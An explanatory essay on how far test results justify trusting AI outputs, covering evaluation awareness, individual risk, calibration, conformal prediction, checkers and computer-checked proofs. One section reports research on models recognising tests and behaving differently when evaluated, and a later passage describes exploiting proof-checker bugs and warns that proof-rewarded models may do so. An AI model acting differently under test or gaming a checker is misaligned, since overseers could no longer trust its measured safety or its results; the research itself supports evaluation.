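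These numbers depend heavily on the choice of rank. MovieLens 100k covers 943 people and 1,682 films, and at rank 50 a table that size has about 129,000 numbers that can vary freely. The 100,000 ratings cannot fix them all, so some disagreement was inevitable. At rank 5 there would be only about 13,000, and the ratings might determine most of them. People also rate inconsistently, so a realistic model need not match every rating exactly, whereas Nickel's versions did. The theorem gives a probability of zero because it allows ratings of any size. If ratings were limited to five stars, an estimate could sometimes be close by luck. Still, developers who reply that taste is simple need evidence for it, and Nickel argues that drawing that evidence from the same test would be circular.

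The website could avoid the problem by collecting ratings actively. If it drew users and films at random and persuaded those users to watch and rate those films, the ordinary test would be valid whatever the pattern of taste. Nickel thinks covering such large domains this way would cost too much, but estimating one overall error rate requires only a sample. If each prediction is either right or wrong, 1,000 random user-film pairs give a margin of error of about three percentage points, whether the table has a million cells or a trillion. Getting people to watch films they would never have chosen is harder, and the overall error rate would still be a poor guide to the error rate for homemakers. To address that gap, Nickel suggests collecting ratings where they would enlarge the *k*-core and involving users in deciding what data to gather.

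### No free lunch, and which cases should count

Nickel's title alludes to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. They show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible world. Suppose a model must predict whether each of three new patients has an infection. If all eight possible combinations of answers are equally likely, any set of predictions will be correct for an average of 1.5 patients, whatever the model learned from earlier patients.

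The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that learning works because the real world has regularities, such as patients with similar symptoms tending to have similar illnesses. Nickel's theorem is harder to dismiss this way because it already grants the developers a regular world with a limited number of tastes and traits. It also concerns whether anyone can find out how well a model has learned, while the no-free-lunch theorems concern whether a method can learn without assumptions. Testing a model on a random sample from the target distribution measures how well it has learned, even in a world with no regularities.

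A better objection is that Nickel's target counts every combination of user and film equally, but nobody uses a film website that way. He applies the same approach to question answering, where each cell is a possible fact made of a subject, a relation and an object. Nearly all such combinations are absurd, like "Paris is married to photosynthesis", so a program that always answered "false" would be right about almost all of them but useless. Nickel agrees that valid conclusions are possible when the target is close to the available data, as it is if the website cares mainly about films that people already tend to watch.

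The uniform target is therefore too demanding as a description of ordinary use, but the same problem arises with any target that gives real weight to cells the data leave undetermined. Ordinary use includes some of these cells, because people want recommendations for films they would not have found themselves and ask language models about obscure subjects as well as popular ones. For the hospital, the undetermined cells are patients with unusual combinations of illnesses and drugs. A system with a good average over common cases could do well or badly on these patients.

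### Systems that can recognise a test

The test cases discussed so far differ from real ones because of how people collected them. Language models raise another problem, because they can often detect from the text they receive that someone is evaluating them. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results no longer represent how it behaves in actual use.

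Running more tests can't fix this. Suppose the hospital assistant never writes a dangerous care plan when it recognises a test, but writes one in every 100 plans in real use. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all, however many the hospital runs. If it recognises only 80 per cent of tests, its failure rate in testing will be one in 500. More tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be five times too low.

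*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The models classified records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Their scores on the c-statistic (called AUROC in machine learning) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Using other records, Needham and colleagues (2025) had found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

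Scores for how well models distinguish tests from real use need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the variation in the models' judgements of real sessions came from which model had produced the session, because some models' writing looks more like real use than others'. The wording of the question also affected the results. Nobody has checked whether the models answered honestly. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they think about being tested unprompted or act on it.

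Smaller models, whose weights anyone can download, are worse at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them and found that 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in the study by Needham and colleagues. Much of this ability may come from recognizing the format of a prompt. When tests could look like casual conversation and real requests could look like exam questions, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed able to detect tests scored close to chance.

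Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are being tested. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied 18.0 per cent of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when the prompt said that the situation was real. The experiment shows that framing can change a safety score by several percentage points. It does not show that models generally behave better when they detect a test, because compliance fell more when they were told the situation was real.

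Other studies do point to inflated scores. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues further trained models on texts about how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which counts as inflation to the extent that they did not become equally cautious in ordinary use. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work in which the research company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that newer downloadable models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates measured safety.

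Anthropic reports that internal activity in its model Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been "only modest". The UK AI Security Institute found that two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in its tests, but the institute could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

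Evaluators can look for signs that a model recognises a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers and counting how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. But the absence of such mentions is only weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless programming convention more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used the convention seven percentage points more often in test-like settings. The gap was 65 points in a smaller model.

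The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by running the assistant on live admissions, through the usual software, and hiding its care plans from staff until the patients have gone home. Doctors can then judge the plans, and nothing the assistant received will have marked the cases as a test. This works for everyday cases. For rare and dangerous situations, testers usually have to invent scenarios, which can be easy to recognise. Anthropic had a set of tests meant to tempt its models into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. It withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. The company wrote of the test set that "we do not trust it to be representative" of how the model would behave in a real emergency of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

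## What a good record says about a single result

Suppose the infection score has passed the hospital's own tests, and the test patients clearly resemble the ones now on the ward. A nurse sees an alarm beside one patient's name. The tests measured how often the system is right across many patients, but she has to decide what to do about this one.

### How many alarms are true

Sensitivity is the share of infected patients for whom the alarm goes off, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients for whom it stays silent. Suppose the alarm has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and 1 per cent of patients have the infection. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are infected, and the alarm goes off for 90 of them. It also goes off for 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are true.

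Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. By Bayes' theorem, it equals

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the infection. The same software with the same sensitivity and specificity can therefore give mostly false alarms on one ward and mostly true ones on another.

| Patients who have the infection | Alarms that are true | Silences that are right |
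|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 82% | 97.4% |

On the ward with a prevalence of 1 per cent, the system classifies 95 per cent of patients correctly, mostly because it raises no alarm for healthy ones. A supplier can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy while a nurse rightly complains that most of the alarms are false.

An alarm that is correct 15 per cent of the time is still useful. It raises the probability of infection from 1 per cent to 15 per cent, which may be enough to justify a blood culture, though perhaps not a course of strong antibiotics.

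### One patient, many groups

The 15 per cent figure covers everyone who sets off the alarm, but the nurse also knows that her patient is 82 and had abdominal surgery on Tuesday. Perhaps 8 per cent of alarms are true among patients over 80, and 40 per cent among patients who have just had surgery. The nurse could look only at patients in both groups, but the hospital may have seen only six of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

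*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the reference class problem with Alice, whose insurer wants the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could compare her with women of her age and blood pressure, or with women who also share her weight, job and marital status. Each choice generally gives a different estimate, and the data don't determine which is right for Alice.

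Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, sees no clear reason why the estimate should settle down as the insurer adds more details, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because each added detail shrinks the group of matching people until only one person is left.

The problem affects real medical predictions. According to *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010), it is well documented that valid methods can give the same person very different risks. One example is QRISK3, a model that British family doctors use to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* found that its predictions for individuals changed substantially once the researchers allowed for differences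 between medical practices.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is accurate on average for the groups they care about. That is sensible advice for a hospital buying software, but somebody still has to choose the groups, and the patient may disagree with that choice.

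Roth and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply. They show that if two models disagree substantially about many people, at least one of them can be improved. Suppose model A gives 2,000 patients an average infection risk of 30 per cent, while model B gives the same patients 10 per cent. If 240 of them turn out to be infected, the true rate is 12 per cent, so model A's average was 18 percentage points too high. Lowering its predictions for these patients by that amount makes it more accurate. The developers can then look for another large group on which the models disagree and repeat the process. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least some minimum amount, so the process must end, leaving two models that agree about almost everyone.

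This process guarantees agreement but not truth. Roth and colleagues imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps each day has a 50 per cent chance of rain, or perhaps God chose the rainy days at random in advance, so that each day's chance is either 0 or 100 per cent. No record of past rain could distinguish these two possibilities. If forecasters agree on 50 per cent, they have the best forecast available to them, but they don't know whether it is tomorrow's true chance of rain.

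### Calibrated but uninformative

A hospital should want predicted risks that match actual outcomes, but a perfectly calibrated system can still be useless. If 1 per cent of patients are infected, a program that gives every patient a score of 1 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the nurse decide whom to examine first.

Dawid compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always announces a 50 per cent chance of rain. The other always announces 0 or 100 per cent and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0, the best possible.

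A stricter test of calibration can also tell them apart. If it rains every other day, the forecaster who always says 50 per cent will fail a test that looks only at odd-numbered days. A tester could use any set of days chosen using information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. Dawid reports that any two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such test must eventually agree. This comes close to defining a single correct risk for an individual case, but that risk depends on what information the forecasters have, and typically no computer program could calculate it.

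Risk estimates for individuals also depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries. It gives an imaginary 54-year-old a 59 per cent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95 per cent interval from 47.7 to 69.3 per cent. In simulations with small training samples, the plausible estimates for one person often ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. Estimates are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics.

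This uncertainty can change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5 per cent. The model's equation gives 5.1 per cent, but averaging over the uncertainty in the equation gives 4.7 per cent. But a narrow interval wouldn't solve the reference class problem, because a model that used different facts about him might give a narrow interval around a different risk.

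### Sets of answers with a guarantee

A system can give a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90 per cent of the time, instead of a single answer with a probability attached. Conformal prediction constructs such sets from any model, good or bad. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version.

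Imagine that the hospital assistant estimates where an infection started by dividing 100 per cent among the lungs, the urinary tract, a wound and a drip line. The hospital wants sets that contain the true source at least 80 per cent of the time. It takes nine past patients whose source doctors have confirmed and whose records the developers did not use for training. For each one, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true source, so a high score means a bad prediction. In order, the nine scores are

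0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90

The hospital then takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of past patients and α is the acceptable share of misses. Here that is 10 × 0.8, so it uses the eighth score, 0.70. For a new patient, it lists every source whose score would be 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the model gives 50 per cent to the lungs, 35 to the urinary tract, 10 to a wound and 5 to a drip line, the set is lungs and urinary tract. If it gives 92 per cent to the lungs, the set is lungs alone.

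The method works because the new patient is no different in kind from the nine past ones. If we put all ten patients' scores in order, the new patient's score is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. The set contains the true source whenever that score is in one of the first eight, which happens 80 per cent of the time. In general, if no two scores are tied,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the truth) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1)

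This guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, but a terrible model will produce lists too long to be useful. The guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the past ones, as they may at another hospital or after clinical practice has changed.

The guarantee is also an average over the past patients the hospital might have picked. With only nine, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate would be below 57 per cent, well short of 80. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 past cases, which typically gives a true rate between 88 and 92 per cent when the target is 90.

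### Why no guarantee covers every individual

The guarantee is an average over patients too. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. If the sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, they meet the 90 per cent target exactly. A patient in group B would get no comfort from that. What she wants is conditional coverage, which means that the set contains the truth at least 90 per cent of the time for patients exactly like her:

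P(the set contains the truth | this patient's record) ≥ 1 − α

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every patient without assumptions about the data.

The proof relies on records with finely measured quantities, such as temperature and weight, almost never repeating exactly. Suppose a tiny group of patients with nearly identical records makes up one in a million of all patients. If the hospital has 1,000 past cases, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none comes from this group. In a world that differed from ours only in that every infection in this group started in a wound, the hospital's data would almost certainly be the same, so the method would produce the same sets. To be right in that world, the sets for this group would have to include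 "wound" at least 90 per cent of the time. The same argument applies to the lungs, the urinary tract and the drip line, so the set would have to list, on average, at least 3.6 of the four possible sources.

When the prediction is a number, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, the average interval would have to be infinitely long. A useless method can meet the requirement by listing every possible answer 90 per cent of the time and no answer the other 10 per cent, whoever the patient is.

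A doctor can reasonably assume that patients with almost the same temperature and weight usually have similar illnesses, and may therefore object that the imagined world is absurd. Under assumptions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's method gets closer to the target for each individual as the data grow, but the hospital's guarantee then depends on the assumption and holds only in the limit. The theorem also doesn't apply to records that repeat exactly, such as ones containing only sex and age band, because the hospital can collect many patients with the same record.

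Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible. Suppose the hospital wants 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of its patients, no matter how someone defines the subgroup. It could crudely aim for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell on a single tenth of patients, they would affect only 5 per cent of that tenth. But this makes the intervals very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

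A hospital can get a useful guarantee if it names the groups in advance. The simplest way is to run the method separately for each group. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5 per cent. With a single threshold, the average error rate was 3.64 per cent for genuine email and 9.06 per cent for spam. With separate thresholds, the rates were 5.10 and 5.15 per cent. He advises against groups with fewer than about 100 past cases.

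Groups can also overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method that guarantees the target in every group on a chosen list. In the basic version, coverage in a group may exceed the target by at most

(number of groups) / ((*n* + 1) × share of patients in the group)

With 1,000 past cases and five groups, the excess is at most 2.5 percentage points for a group that contains 20% of patients. For a group that contains 1% of patients, the limit is 50 points, which is too high to rule anything out, so the sets may be much longer than necessary.

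The hospital could therefore promise 90 per cent coverage both for patients over 80 and for patients who have just had surgery. Coverage could still be much lower for patients who, like the 82-year-old, belong to both groups. The hospital could list those patients as a separate group, but it would then face the shortage of similar cases that made the reference class problem hard.

### Letting the system abstain

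A system can be set to answer only when its confidence passes some threshold and to leave the other cases to a person. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction. Suppose the assistant names the most likely source of infection for 1,000 patients, with these results.

| When the assistant answers | Answers | Wrong answers | Error rate | Cases left to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
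| Confidence of at least 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| Confidence of at least 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent gives doctors another 300 cases, 30 of which the assistant got wrong. If these cases are hard for doctors too, and they get 12 per cent wrong, they will make 36 mistakes. The higher threshold would then make the assistant's record look better while causing six more mistakes overall. The hospital should therefore measure the combined error rate of the assistant and the doctors.

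Abstention also works only if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 90 per cent confidence would either answer every question or abstain on all of them, whatever the threshold.

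A hospital might instead accept an answer whenever the conformal set contains only one. But the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those cases separately. With 1,000 patients and 90 per cent coverage, the sets omit the correct answer for about 100 patients. If 400 patients have a single-answer set and all 100 errors are among them, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes, which would reveal this problem.

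Disagreement between models can also be a reason to abstain. After the process that Roth and colleagues describe, two models might agree to within one percentage point on 99 per cent of people. Kasey is in the other 1 per cent. That group is small enough for an institution to send its cases to a panel of experts, or to use the more favourable forecast for each person. Models that agree may still share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

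### When a language model states its confidence

Language models can express their confidence in words, such as "I am 90 per cent sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes these statements from the model's probabilities for each word it chooses and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. One of these signals can be well calibrated when another isn't, and most users see only the words.

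Stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test 15 of the leading models available by July 2026. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but scored worse than a baseline that answered at random with calibrated confidence. Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

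Models are also more confident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in an answer when the model gave it and when the user did. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave them but as high as 60 per cent when the model did. Overall, models' confidence did not clearly differ between their right and wrong answers.

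A model's stated confidence may partly measure something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stated their confidence and later chose either to commit to their answer or to abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calibrated word probabilities, the remainder still predicted the choice but was hardly better than chance at predicting correctness.

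A model's internal activity may nevertheless indicate its accuracy better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Adjusting the internal activity so that stated confidence matched this signal made stated confidence considerably better calibrated. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a supplier's model usually lacks.

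The hospital can still treat "90 per cent sure" as a raw score and compare it with the outcomes of past cases. If only 700 of 1,000 such answers were right, staff should read "90 per cent sure" as 70 per cent. This corrects the calibration, but it doesn't let staff tell right answers from wrong ones given with the same stated confidence.

### What staff can say about one unchecked output

A truthful statement about an unchecked result describes a group and how the result's reliability was measured in that group. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might say the model predicts that 30 out of 100 people with the same characteristics as the patient would die within five years. The doctor doesn't know whether this patient will be one of the 30.

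The doctor could tell the 82-year-old that 4 of the last 50 alarms for patients over 80 on these wards were true. That is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 19 per cent. The doctor should add that alarms are true more often after surgery, and that the hospital has seen too few patients like her to combine the two figures reliably. It would be false to say that she probably has an infection because the system is 95 per cent accurate.

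Mukundan and colleagues argue that a good average record isn't enough to justify a consequential decision about one person, because that person may differ from the comparison group in some way the data leave out. If a nurse can see that her patient is shivering and confused, and the model had no access to those signs, she has good reason to order a blood culture even if the model's alarm hasn't gone off.

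The same reasoning applies when the assistant calculates a drug dose. If it got 1,000 randomly chosen doses right, its error rate for patients like those is unlikely to be above 0.3 per cent. That may be a good reason to give the next ordinary patient the dose without checking it, if a mistake would do little harm. It is a much weaker reason when the patient has a rare combination of illnesses that hardly appeared among the 1,000. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose doesn't need to rely on the assistant's record.

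## Results that can be checked without trusting the system

When a pharmacist recalculates a dose that an AI assistant suggested, her check doesn't depend on how the assistant arrived at it. She doesn't need to draw a random sample or assume that this patient resembles earlier ones.

### Checking the output instead of the program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a theory of program checking in the late 1980s. Proving that a complicated program is correct is hard, and testing it leaves doubt about the inputs nobody tried. They proposed pairing the program with a checker, a second program that examines each output as it appears and either accepts it or reports a fault. The checker should do something easier than the original task, or at least different, because repeating the calculation may repeat the same mistake.

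*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example of a complicated program that sorts a long list. A simple checker can confirm that the output is in order and has the right length, but a faulty program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 would pass both tests. The checker can catch nearly all such faults by converting each item into a scrambled number, adding up the numbers for the original list and for the output, and comparing the totals. Reordering the items doesn't change the total, but replacing one almost always does.

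A good checker makes even an unreliable program useful. Suppose a program gives wrong answers nine times in ten, at random, and the checker catches all of them. Running the program until an answer passes takes ten tries on average, and the answer that passes is right.

Some answers are hard to check on their own, so a certifying algorithm returns extra evidence with each one, called a witness or certificate. Suppose a program reports that 6 is the largest number that divides both 84 and 30. Anyone can confirm that 6 divides both, but perhaps a larger number does too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a program that also returns two whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which

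(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The user now has a proof of this one answer without knowing anything about how the program found it.

According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues argued in 2011 that every algorithm should be certifying, meaning that it should give a witness along with its answer. They wanted it to be obvious why the witness proves the answer right, and they wanted the witness to be easy to check, preferably in time proportional to the amount of data the checker reads.

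Checking a result can take a lot of computation, particularly when the claim is that something doesn't exist. *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41* (2026) concerns how many sets of six numbers, chosen from 12, are needed so that any four of the 12 appear together in at least one set. A program can confirm that 41 sets are enough by looking for each of the 495 possible groups of four, but to confirm that 40 are too few, it has to rule out every way of choosing 40. The proof splits this second task into 47 cases, and the largest certificate takes up 3 gigabytes. A computer needed about 47 minutes to solve that case and another 29 to check the certificate. Checking was not much faster than solving, but the checker is a much simpler program than the solver.

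### A random test for a matrix product

Some checks rely on chance and still come very close to certainty. One, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, tests the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which takes up most of the running time of many learned models. Suppose a program takes two square matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. To check C without recomputing AB, the tester tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list *r* of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by *r*, and multiplies A by the result. The tester then compares this result, A(B*r*), with C*r*. If C is the right product, the two always match.

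For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50 for the last entry.

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match, error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match, error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch, error found |
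| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch, error found |

Half of the possible lists expose the error here, and at least half will for any wrong product. If an entry in C is wrong and every coin has been tossed except the one for its column, changing that last toss from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides, in that entry's row, by the size of the error. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two results. A wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and all of 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

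Recomputing the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a list three times, and each time takes up to a million multiplications, so 20 rounds take at most 60 million, or 6 per cent as many. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist and would narrow the gap somewhat.

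The probability in Freivalds' test comes entirely from the tester's coin tosses. The zero-failure bound required test cases drawn at random from the target distribution, and the conformal guarantee was an average over patients, but Freivalds' test gives the same assurance for every pair of matrices. It would work even against a program designed to cheat, provided the tester tosses the coins after receiving C.

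The test also gives only narrow assurance. Computers usually round decimals, so the two sides may differ slightly even when the multiplication was done properly. The tester therefore has to allow a tolerance, which can let small errors through. A hospital could use the test to confirm that a supplier's computer had multiplied its matrices correctly while producing an infection score, but this would not show that the patient's risk was 80 per cent.

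### The hospital's doses

The dosing rule is simple enough for a checker to apply, but the assistant may misread the record, which could contain several weights, some old and some in pounds. The hospital could require the assistant to return a witness with each dose, consisting of the weight it used and that weight's location in the record. If the record stores weights in a standard form, a short, ordinary program can confirm that the entry exists, that no later entry replaces it, and that the formula gives the stated dose for that weight. When a check fails, the software withholds the dose and calls the pharmacist. An assistant that misread one record in 20 could still be safe to use this way, because its misreadings would cause delays instead of wrong doses.

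Every dose that passes meets the specification, but the checker can't detect a faulty scale or a formula that leaves out kidney function. If the hospital adds a rule for patients with failing kidneys, the checker can apply that too.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians have taken the use of certificates furthest. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. Lean's tools fill in routine steps, can search for parts of the proof automatically, and produce a fully explicit proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by fixed logical rules. The tools can therefore contain mistakes without making a false theorem pass. Users can also export proofs and check them with independent software, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes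 in *The State of Lean*.

A proof assistant's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. This makes proof assistants useful for checking the work of language models, which can produce a lot of plausible mathematics that contains mistakes.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the computer-checked proof in Lean in 11 days, following a simplified form of Wiles's argument. It has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate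 theorems. Many of the agents' early attempts failed, which slowed the work but could not make the finished proof wrong.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents directed by its staff translated that proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

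The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and forgotten conditions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe working around the problem in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The classification itself turned out to be true, but for decades mathematicians had relied on a proof that was partly faulty.

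A certificate can be short. The Jacobian conjecture proposed that a certain kind of map built from polynomials always has an inverse of the same kind. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, crediting the model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The counterexample is a single formula that can be checked without following the model's reasoning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the same day, verifies it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

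### Trusting the checker and the axioms

A checker can contain mistakes too, even when it is short. LEDA, a library of programs for problems about networks, includes a program that finds the largest possible matching, which is a set of permitted pairs in which nothing has two partners. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* reports that an attempt to prove its one-page checker correct revealed that the checker never tested whether the pairs were permitted. One of LEDA's advocates used to say that people could assume such simple programs were correct. If a hospital had used this checker when pairing patients who could safely share a room, it might have approved two who could not.

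A second program could check the checker, but then someone would have to check the second program. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes this as "an endless loop of validations". It instead generates the checker from a formal proof in a proof assistant. Someone still has to check the proof assistant's kernel, but the kernel is small, thousands of different results can depend on it, and many people have reason to examine it.

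Even a kernel that many people have examined can fail. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, written with AI help, which Lean accepted because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but the proof got past it by exploiting a different one. The developers, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, said they released a fix within an hour of the bug report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

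Someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, since Kumar's proof required deliberately malicious code. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a model rewarded for each proof the kernel accepts. Reviewers could easily see the cheating in Kumar's proof, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. An undetected false proof would matter little for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already accepted for other reasons, but a great deal for a new theorem whose only proof is millions of lines that nobody has read.

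*Solution of the propeller conjecture in ℝ³* (2011) quotes the computer scientist Uri Zwick's warning that a compiler, an operating system or a processor might make a correct program give the wrong result. Compiling the program with several compilers and running it on different processors makes this less likely.

Readers also have to check the axioms, the statements that a proof takes for granted. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it "proved" the theorem in a few lines. It asked Lean for a small piece of a text at an extremely distant position. By Lean's logical definition, the piece is empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean's native_decide command lets a proof take the result of compiled code for granted. The firm could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and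 any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

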